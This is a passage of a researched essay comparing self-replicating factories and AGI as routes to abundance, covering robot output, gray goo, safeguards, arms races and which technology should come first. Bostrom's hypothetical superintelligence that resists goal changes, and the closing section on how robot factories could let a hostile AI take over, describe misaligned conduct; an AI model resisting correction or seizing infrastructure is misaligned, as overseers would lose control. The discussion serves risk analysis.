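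Such an era would barely be long enough to reach abundance. Output would have to double every year and a half to rise tenfold in five years, or every three years to rise tenfold in ten.

### When AI might be ready

Forecasts for AI disagree by a decade or more. The Autofac Era predicts that AI will do almost all mental work by about 2028. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 only a 14% chance. AI has already begun to produce proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder points out, but proving theorems is only one kind of mental work.

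Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI could sustain itself. One participant would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but thinks it would not have enough robot bodies. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because of their "brains". If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful at once, and the shortage of bodies would depend on how fast factories could build more.

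In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design and finally chip production. It argues that AI companies can train a new model in about three months and can generate all the data they need to automate their own research. New chip factories take years to build, and robotics has been a relatively slow part of AI. Forethought very roughly estimates a 50% chance that software improvements alone would make AI progress accelerate.

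This order is plausible, but it applies more to chip plants than to Autofacs, which would import their chips. A robot could learn to run a lathe long before robots could build a chip plant. Even so, software has the advantage of quicker feedback than any factory. A programmer can rerun a failed test in minutes, but an engineer may have to wait six months to learn whether a bearing lasts that long.

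If AGI did come first, it would still have to design a self-replicating factory, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long that kind of work would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers pick one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and estimate how long development would take. The only public example it identifies is Binder's solar power system.

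The reader's estimate of 100 to 1,000 person-years of engineering work gives a rough timeline for the Autofac. A team of 100 people would need one to ten years. A thousand AI engineers of the same ability, working day and night, would need between one week and three months. Building and testing prototypes would then take up nearly all the time, so AGI could cut years from the factory route but probably not reduce it to months.

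### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than the year before, and the total grew by 9%. At that rate, the number of robots doubles every eight years and rises tenfold in 27. This doesn't look like the growth of machines that multiply themselves, and neither does the federation's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

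Humanoid production is growing much faster, from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* gives a figure above 20,000, with only about 10% in real-world use. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the robotics federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for professional work, and most applications were specialised and often needed a remote human operator.

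Counts for 2026 also vary. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) uses data from Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* uses Counterpoint's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) adds a Chinese industry alliance's higher count. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted over 19,000 robots from China, or 77.9% of the total, which implies about 24,000 worldwide. Fortune (2026) is the source for Bank of America's forecast.

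| Organisation | First half of 2026 | All of 2026 (forecast) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | about 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | – |
| IDC | about 24,000 | – | – |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 from China alone | – | – |
| Bank of America | – | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels. Counterpoint gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or fewer than 1,000 robots, which strengthens the suspicion that the 16,123 sales Vesti.bg reported include simpler machines.

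Most of these robots don't make anything. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's breakdown, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing data, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots. Smart Analytics says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" may well include robots that entertain visitors at trade fairs.

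Carmakers are testing humanoids in ones and tens, a federation official told Reuters (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times). Price is probably not why they use so few. The parts of a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, close to the $30,000 price at which Binder's robot would pay for itself in weeks. If these robots could replace factory workers, manufacturers would be buying thousands of them.

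### How many humanoids by 2030

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. Building factories would take up much of 2028, since it takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

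The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and today's entire annual supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands could each need three times as many. But reducer suppliers can expand more easily than chipmakers because the parts don't require clean rooms or nanometre precision.

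Wartime production suggests that factories could grow faster still. When the United States entered the Second World War, the yearly growth of its fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Similar speed-ups would bring humanoid production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière prefer their lower figures, which account for the parts. Their estimates also leave out robots that build robots, so growth could be faster once many robots were at work.

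Even 10 million robots working every hour of the year would match the hours of only about 44 million full-time workers, a little over 1% of the world's labour force. So on either route, a breakthrough in 2027 would not bring material abundance by 2030.

Manufacturers' targets are less reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Tesla didn't announce until October 2026 that it had started making the first production-quality units, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). According to Smart Analytics, companies outside China shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in total in the first half of 2026.

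Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, now wants the company to make 20,000 humanoid robots a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, twice as many as the world's current supply of reducers allows. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* reports that he also concedes the robot isn't ready for open-ended tasks. Bank of America's forecasts have been more accurate so far. It predicted 18,000 shipments for 2025, which is within the range of later production estimates.

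### What would have to happen for factories to come first

For specialised factories to deliver abundance before AGI, several things would have to go right together:

- Robots would soon have to run a machine shop with only a few hours of human help a year.
- The AI that made this possible would have to stay specialised for a decade or more, because general AI proved much harder or governments held it back.
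- Human engineers would have to design the mines, steel mills and power systems without help from AGI, and other factories would have to supply billions of sets of electronics.
- Investors would have to pay for years of development before the factories could compete with ordinary ones.

Investors currently favour AI over robotics. Bank of America estimates that humanoid robotics attracted $4.3 billion in 2025, about 3% of Meta's capital budget for 2026. Feynman himself thinks the machine that succeeds may be a humanoid that takes over jobs in existing factories one at a time, rather than a new machine like the Autofac.

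The time needed for copying is another handicap. If windmills lengthen each cycle from five weeks to 14, one Autofac would take about nine years to become the 30 billion that abundance requires, provided electronics never run short. If development takes ten years first, abundance would arrive around 2046. Five years of development and a thousand machines at the start could bring that forward to 2038. If the supply of electronics were limited to a billion sets a year, abundance would take more than 30 years after development in either case.

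For the factory route to come clearly first, AGI would have to stay out of reach for that whole period. Some forecasters think it might, but this looks unlikely. It is much more plausible that specialised AI will cut the staff of ordinary factories by 90% in the 2030s, which would make many goods cheaper without bringing abundance. If AGI then arrived, its owners would use it in those factories, and the two routes would merge.

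## The dangers of machines that copy themselves

Machines that multiply quickly enough to bring abundance could also do a lot of damage before anyone stopped them. Runaway copying is mostly a worry with molecular machines, which would be too small to see and might copy themselves in minutes. On either route, though, people could use fast-growing factories to make weapons.

### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before. The danger would come from replicators that could survive outside the bottle. Drexler thought that artificial plants with leaves no better than ordinary solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria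 could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

People called this scenario gray goo, although the machines needn't be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

The idea reached a wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired* magazine. Joy wanted people to "relinquish" emerging biological, information and nanotechnologies. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

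### How fast replicators could consume living things

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to quantify the threat. Freitas estimates that the smallest replicator able to feed on living matter would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. All living things weigh about 5 trillion tonnes, and their carbon could make about 1.2 trillion tonnes of diamond-like machines. A single replicator and its copies would reach that weight after 109 doublings, or three hours, if nothing interfered.

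Wind would take about a month to carry replicators around the world from a single site, but someone who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours.

Heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, so a kilogram that copied itself every 100 seconds would give off a megawatt. The planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. In his model, the replicators can release

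P = 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

while the Earth's average temperature stays at T, measured from absolute zero. The first term is the heat the Earth radiates into space and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. If T rises by 4°C, P is about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times the power people use now.

Freitas concludes that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world without warming the Earth by more than 4°C. That figure looks too high. Freitas counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of that matter would become replicators. The resulting total is five times the energy that Freitas says burning the whole biosphere would release. Making 1.2 trillion tonnes of replicators would release 1.2 × 10²³ joules, which the Earth could shed in about four and a half months within the same limit.

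Even so, his main point holds, because four months is long enough for satellites to detect the heat. But Drexler has suggested that much more careful chemistry might release only a thousandth as much heat, which would cut the four months to hours, though nobody has a design that efficient.

Replicators might also run short of materials. Proposed designs contain 4 to 8% sulfur, while living matter contains about 0.2%, so a replicator could spend most of its time looking for sulfur. Replicators that copied themselves slowly to avoid detection would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require consuming between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

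Machines that floated in the air would be harder to deal with. They could take carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from sunlight, and Freitas calculates that they could block out the sun two days after the release of a single one. Three and a half hours would pass between a 1% dimming, which present instruments can detect, and complete darkness. Dust monitors a million times more sensitive than that would give about 14 hours' warning.

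His defence is a fleet of small robots that would drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in a day. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes and would have to be ready at a million sites beforehand. Only a civilisation that already had molecular manufacturing could build it, so the defence would be useless against whoever mastered the technology first.

Other defences would require constant surveillance. Freitas calculates that about a thousand cubic metres of microscopic robots could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. That is a small amount of machinery, but whoever controlled it would have access to every living body. Freitas and Merkle report that Joy objected to such a shield. They reply that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly delay responsible groups working on defences.

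### Safeguards and what they cost

Freitas thinks a replicator that could eat living things is very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would need years of deliberate design. In a 2004 paper on safe manufacturing, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines (Drexler 2004, *You have been 'grey gooed'*). No single machine in a desktop factory like Drexler's could find raw materials, supply its own power and copy itself in the wild, but the number of factories could grow exponentially.

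A car factory doesn't need cars that can copy themselves, and giving every tool in a nanofactory the ability to process raw material from its surroundings would waste effort. This is a convincing answer to the fear of an accident, but it doesn't rule out sabotage or war, since somebody could build a wild replicator on purpose.

Designers have suggested four main safeguards:

| Safeguard | Cost in usefulness | Would it stop a deliberate builder? |
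|---|---|---|
| Imported parts: the system can't make some essential components | High when growth is fast, because the number of machines can't grow faster than the supply of parts | Only one who can't buy or make the parts |
| Special feedstock: the machines can use only purified chemicals not found in nature | Low in a factory, but it rules out machines that live on dirt or air | No, though a machine with a broader diet is much harder to design |
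| Broadcast instructions: the machines have no stored program and stop when the signal stops | Low for identical molecular machines, high for a metal workshop | No, because the builder could run a transmitter or add onboard computers |
| Fixed installation: every tool stays in place and depends on the factory's power and conveyors | Almost none for making goods, but it rules out mobile machines for medicine or cleaning up pollution | No |

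Designers can combine several of these. Freitas and Merkle describe two facing surfaces on which tiny robot arms build more arms from parts printed with chipmaking methods, doubling in number from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. The arms get their power and instructions from outside, and an arm that fell off would be as harmless as a loose screw. They call this design "inherently safe".

The factory route has a conflict between fast growth and safety that a nanofactory mostly avoids. Feynman and the designers of lunar factories want closure to be as high as possible, because imports limit growth. But if a factory needs chips from outside, its suppliers can stop it. Auxons, the proposed desert robots, would give up nearly all the protection in the table, because they are meant to run on dirt, air and sunlight without a central computer.

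Drexler has also suggested limiting what a nanofactory can make, so that its owner can't use it to produce weapons. This might work for household machines, as long as nobody bypassed the limits, but a government that designed its own factories would build them without the limits.

### Why large factories are easier to stop

An Autofac would finish less than 3% of one copy in a day. In the same time, a molecular replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds could double 86 times, growing from a single machine to about 130,000 tonnes of them, if it never ran out of raw material. People would have time to hold meetings about an Autofac and send inspectors before it finished its first copy.

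Large machines also depend on things that are easy to find. Forethought points out that individual robots probably won't copy themselves, and that copying will take a whole set of factories making parts for one another's machines. A colony of Autofacs would need steel mills, windmills and regular deliveries of electronics. Anyone who wanted to stop it could cut the power, hold back the deliveries or bomb the steel mills, without hunting down every machine.

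Auxons don't depend on deliveries, so withholding supplies wouldn't stop them. But at one doubling every six months, a colony would take almost four years to grow from a football field to a square kilometre, and bulldozers could break up its tracks and furnaces. A few escaped robots couldn't rebuild the colony without that equipment. Microscopic replicators would be much more dangerous, because a single survivor could start copying itself again.

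All this assumes that nobody defends the factories. If they belong to a powerful state, other countries could see them and still be unable to stop them.

### How a lead becomes dominance

Gray goo may also be the wrong danger to start with. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a 2000 mailing-list reply to Freitas, argued that the first weapons from molecular manufacturing would be better versions of familiar ones, such as diamond jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons. People would have to survive those before anyone could threaten the biosphere. Even if Freitas were right in every detail, that wouldn't show there was a safe path to nanotechnology.

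Fast growth makes this kind of danger worse on either route, because it turns a short lead into a large one. If two countries start at the same size and follow the same path, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (ordinary growth of 3%) | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |
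| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |

Binder warns that if production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. He argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity. Robots would make the weapons and increasingly fight with them, so a small population would no longer be much of a handicap.

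A country's starting size still matters. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant through growth alone. Davidson argues that if every country's growth accelerated in the same way, a country would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. A country with a quarter of world output could pass that threshold by doubling its output twice before the rest began to grow, while a country with 1% would need almost seven doublings. A small state is therefore less likely to become dominant than Binder's argument suggests.

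The table also shows why accelerating growth favours the leader. With a constant doubling time, a two-year lead always puts the leader ahead by the same ratio. If better machines shorten the doubling time from a year to three months, that ratio rises from 4 to 256. Trade and the spread of technology would work against this, since other countries could buy the robots or copy the designs. One LessWrong reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects fewer leaks once AI systems replace the people who know the secrets, and thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

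Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. One way would be to keep consumption low. A government that ignored its citizens' wishes could reinvest nearly all of the country's output, while an elected one would probably have to let people consume some of it.

Having four times as many factories as a rival wouldn't guarantee victory. A country with a few hundred nuclear missiles could still deter a much richer rival, unless the rival used its output to build defences that worked. But the prospect of such defences could cause a war, because the weaker side would have a reason to strike before they were finished.

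Rivals would also find it hard to tell what a fast-growing country intended. When output doubles every year, the best way to have many weapons in five years is to spend the first four building factories. A government planning a war would therefore look much like one planning to give everybody a house, and its rivals would learn little from counting its tanks.

This would pressure everyone to join the race. If the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, Binder writes, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from getting the robots and AI systems.

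Leaders would also have less time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century happened ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

### Cheap weapons and damage to the environment

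A nanofactory could let small groups make some of these weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) singles out new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium, both of which would become much easier to make. Atomically precise manufacturing is Drexler's later name for molecular manufacturing. Designers could also improve a weapon quickly, because the factory could make and test a new version immediately.

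At Freitas's rate of a kilogram an hour, one household nanofactory could make 84 two-kilogram drones a week. Each would cost about $2 at his price, or $30 including the electricity that Phoenix's design needs. Nuclear weapons would remain harder to make, because a nanofactory can rearrange atoms but can't turn carbon into uranium, and governments could still monitor uranium mines and ore.

Ordinary self-replicating factories would pose a smaller version of this problem. An Autofac makes metal parts from drawings, so it could make most of a gun. But anyone with a good machine shop can already make guns, so an Autofac would help criminals less than a nanofactory would.

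Cheap manufacturing would also make surveillance cheap. A government could afford a camera and a microphone for every room, and the fear of homemade weapons would give it an excuse to install them.

Growth could damage the environment even if nobody misused the machines. As miners moved to ore containing 0.15% copper, each tonne of metal would leave nearly 700 tonnes of waste rock, up from 200 tonnes at today's 0.5%. Freitas's heat formula also applies to factories. An economy ten times as large as today's, running on nuclear power and using ten times as much energy, would warm the planet directly by less than 0.1°C. Five more doublings would raise this to about 2.6°C. Direct heating is therefore a minor problem at the output that material abundance requires, but could become serious within five years if the economy kept doubling annually. Solar power would add less heat, since the ground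 already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels would catch.

### What the reviews concluded

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) based its review mainly on conversations with five specialists. They generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but disagreed about how soon it might become dangerous. Drexler and Phoenix thought it could take as little as a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. Eleven years have passed without the large programme that Drexler and Phoenix had in mind, so their forecast remains untested.

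The specialists did agree that close observers of the field were very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Drexler and Phoenix also considered gray goo less urgent than other risks, although Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make it one day. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the review, had worked with Drexler before and relied heavily on his views because, he said, so few other people had worked on the subject.

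Hilton (2022), in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saw more possible benefits. Better medicine could protect people from pandemics, and precise defensive weapons might reduce the danger from nuclear ones. Hilton was unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether anyone should speed it up.

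Open Philanthropy and Hilton differ more clearly about what to do now. Open Philanthropy suggested that policy research might be better left until scientists agreed whether the technology was feasible. Hilton wanted at least two or three people working on the problem full time, when only about one was. His position seems more reasonable, because two or three salaries are a small price for early warning about a weapon that could spread widely.

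Hilton reports estimates by Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, who gave advanced nanotechnology a 20 to 70% chance of being possible in principle and a 4 to 5% chance of arriving by 2040. These imply that, if it is possible, it has a 6 to 25% chance of arriving by then. Snodin called his 2040 estimate unstable and made it before the recent progress in AI, which could bring the date forward.

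More recent work has done little to settle the matter. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complain that older, speculative papers still dominate the literature and take too little account of recent advances and practical limits. This criticism applies to most of the figures for gray goo, because they assume machines that nobody knows how to build.

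Hilton expected warning signs before the technology became dangerous, such as companies forming to develop it. By that standard, CBN Nano Technologies is already a warning sign. But its work is so early that governments probably have many years to prepare, unless AI greatly speeds it up.

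## The debate over which path is safer

Both routes carry a risk of catastrophe, but people may be able to influence which risk they face first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called this kind of choice "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, doubted that governments could stop any technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals does some good even if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could kill everyone. Governments and funders can still affect when a technology arrives. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology attacks in place before many independent groups could carry them out.

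In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives historical examples of how much the order of inventions can matter. If people had invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. If they had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, they might have had settlements away from Earth that could survive a nuclear war.

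Sandberg also reviews past bans, which tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. A colony of self-replicating factories would be easy to see, but many people would want one. Training the most capable AI systems also takes huge data centres, though someone could copy a finished system onto other computers. A finished nanofactory would be the hardest of the three to control, since it could fit on a desk.

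### Which technologies count as protective

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers. Public opposition has probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A monopoly can also make a technology easier to restrict. The United States was able to restrict China's access to the machines that print the most advanced chips by putting pressure on one firm, the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market.

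Nielsen's more basic criticism is that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country with one might be more willing to attack first. Vaccines protect people, but an army that has vaccinated its soldiers could spread the disease. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

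Self-replicating factories are just as ambiguous, because the same factory could build houses, missiles or the nets that Freitas wanted for catching airborne replicators. Differential technological development is therefore easier to apply to particular projects, such as a better way to shut factories down, than to a whole route to abundance.

Opinions about which technologies are protective also change with fashion. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up because it could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it that way today, and wonders whether this is partly because people talked more about nanotechnology then and more about AI now.

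### The case for superintelligence first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. He thought people would probably have to face the risks of superintelligence eventually, whichever came first. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then still face the risks of superintelligence. He concluded that the total risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

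Those two conditions conflict, because care takes time. Bostrom also recognized that the builders might make a superintelligence that served only themselves, or that a well-meaning team might give it the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence with that goal could turn the Earth into paperclip factories and resist anyone who tried to change its goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar argument in 2008. He thought the best order depended mainly on whether either technology would help people deal with the other, and had little to do with how dangerous each was in itself. He expected a friendly AI to help a great deal with nanotechnology, but couldn't see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI friendly. He also doubted that defences against nanotechnology would be ready in time without AI, since attackers usually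 need less sophisticated technology than defenders. Guns, for example, came centuries before bulletproof vests.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described how superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful replicators and a working defence. If human researchers needed two years to make a replicator and 12 to make the defence, the world would be exposed for ten years. If AI made all the work 20 times faster, it would be exposed for six months.

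Nielsen points out that this calculation changes if AI helps attackers more than defenders. A defence may need a lot of construction as well as research. If the replicator took a twentieth of the time but the defence still took 12 years to build, the dangerous period would grow from ten years to almost 12.

Bostrom thought that without superintelligence, controlling nanotechnology might require force. If dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defences, responsible countries would have to stop the technology from spreading. As a last resort, he thought they should attack a country that refused to regulate it. A world that develops nanotechnology before superintelligence might therefore have to choose between war and a risk of extinction.

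### Why cheap computers could make AI more dangerous

New factories could also make the later step to superintelligence more dangerous by making computers cheap. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives several reasons. With more computing power, developers could build a powerful AI by brute force without understanding it. Small groups could afford to try, and they might care less about safety. The first success could also spread very quickly.

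*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls this last problem a computing overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains unsolved, there may already be enough computers to run more AIs than there are people when somebody solves it. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers could now match between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. If there were a thousand times as many computers by the time someone wrote the software, they could run one million to 100 million human-level minds almost immediately.

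Sandberg and Shulman argued in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. With fewer spare computers, AI developers would have to wait for new hardware, which would give other people more time to react.

The argument applies much better to molecular manufacturing than to metal factories. A nanofactory might make computers as easily as anything else. Feynman's Autofacs would import their chips, though they could still make parts for data centres and power stations. The world has been building computers very quickly without either technology, so it has already lost some of the safety of an early singularity.

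### Working the comparison with probabilities

A simple calculation shows what the ordering argument depends on. Let a be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it comes first, and a′ the chance if it comes after the new manufacturing. Let n be the chance that the manufacturing causes a catastrophe if people manage it alone, and n′ the chance if a superintelligence helps them. The chances of surviving both are

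AI first: (1 − a)(1 − n′)

Manufacturing first: (1 − n)(1 − a′)

The table starts with a and a′ at 20%, n at 10% and n′ at zero. These numbers are only illustrations. Each later row changes the starting assumptions as described.

| Assumptions | Survival, AI first | Survival, manufacturing first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 80% | 72% |
| Cheap computers raise a′ to 30% | 80% | 63% |
| More time for safety research lowers a′ to 10% | 80% | 81% |
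| The same, but 20 more years without superintelligence add a 0.5% yearly risk of some other catastrophe | 80% | 73% |
| Superintelligence doesn't make the manufacturing safer, so n′ is 10% | 72% | 72% |
| After abundance, there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence | 80% | 81% |
| The manufacturing uses large metal factories, with n at 2% and a′ at 15% | 80% | 83% |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right under the starting assumptions, for any positive value of n. If superintelligence removes the danger of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology does not reduce the danger of superintelligence, then developing superintelligence first is safer because it means facing one risk instead of two.

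Manufacturing first is safer if it lowers the later AI risk enough. When n′ is zero, the condition is

a′ < (a − n)/(1 − n)

With a at 20% and n at 10%, the delay has to cut the AI risk almost in half, to about 11%. With a at 50%, it only has to cut the risk to 44%. If n is larger than a, no reduction is enough. People who think AI is much more dangerous than new factories therefore have a good reason to want the factories first, while people who fear replicators more should want AI first.

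The last row matters for the factory route. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were comparing superintelligence with nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere. Large factories are probably less dangerous than that, so even a modest improvement in AI safety could justify building them first. But the calculation does not show whether people could arrange that order.

### The case for factories first

The main attraction of the factory route is that people could become rich without giving control to a mind they don't understand. A failed Autofac would waste steel, but people could try again, which might be impossible after a failed superintelligence. If factories had already ended poverty, people could also spend longer on AI safety, because nobody would need superintelligence to feed or house them.

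One reader of *Superintelligence 27* wanted programmable self-replicating machines working in space before anyone built AI, so that people would still have food and energy after a disaster such as a volcanic winter. This is a sensible precaution, though greenhouses and food stores on Earth would probably provide protection sooner.

Another reader argued from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Perhaps something usually destroys civilisations before they spread through space, and it probably isn't a superintelligence that goes on to colonise the galaxy, since astronomers might have seen one. Self-replicating space robots would let a civilisation spread before the unknown danger arrived. But this would ensure only that machines survived, and the argument rests on a guess about why space looks empty.

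The weakest part of the case is the claim that rich people would stop hurrying to build AGI. By Binder's measure, wealthy Americans already have material abundance, yet American companies and investors are leading the race. They want profits, scientific discoveries and an advantage over rivals, and they would still want these if houses were cheap. Governments would also fear what another country might do with superintelligence. Abundance could make a slowdown more popular with voters, but companies and governments would still have reasons to compete.

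The extra 20 years would help only if people used them to learn how to control AI. Companies might instead spend the time making AI more powerful. Safety research could also be hard to do well before the dangerous systems exist, because researchers would have to guess what those systems would be like. The reduction in a′ is therefore plausible but far from guaranteed.

### Copying human brains before building new minds

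Nanotechnology might help with AI safety after all if it allowed people to copy a human mind. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three kinds of AGI:

- Programmers could design one from the ground up.
- Researchers could borrow some features of the brain to make a neuromorphic AGI.
- They could scan one person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which is whole brain emulation.

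Eth considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous. It would be as messy as a brain, so it would be hard to give it chosen values, and it wouldn't necessarily have a person's compassion. An emulation would inherit the values of the person whose brain was scanned. Psychologists know something about spotting dangerous people, and one more human-level mind would be unlikely to take over a world that already has billions.

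People would probably still go on to build a more powerful AGI from the ground up. Eth argues that emulations could help them do it safely. Robin Hanson estimates that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than biological humans, so they could do a year of work in less than nine hours. Emulations could also give an AI much more feedback about what people value.

Eth thinks emulation would need nanotechnology, in the form of tiny probes inside a living brain, because much of the brain's activity happens inside its cells and at the junctions between them. Microscopes that destroy the brain can show its structure but not how it works, and scanners such as MRI don't capture enough detail. Bostrom had made the same exception in 2002, writing that nanotechnology would greatly help people reach superintelligence by copying minds.

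This plan could fail in several ways. Knowledge of the brain might lead to a neuromorphic AGI before anyone finished an emulation. Businesses might copy the most profitable workers rather than the kindest, and intense competition between emulations could leave little time for safety. *Superintelligence 27* adds that humans often aren't very nice, and that nobody knows how an edited copy of a human mind would behave.

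Eth's argument supports developing better brain probes, not nanotechnology as a whole, and metal factories would hardly help. AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning since he wrote. The most capable AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing and don't fit neatly into his three categories. Emulation would probably come first only if people held back other kinds of AI for decades.

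### What robot factories would give a hostile AI

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes. An AI that attempted this today would still depend on people to run power stations, replace broken computer parts and make new chips. If it killed or alienated those people, it would soon stop working.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought point out that many routes to AI takeover require the AI to control new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth from robot factories could make a takeover possible sooner. The factories would also produce more energy and computing power, which would speed up the intelligence explosion.

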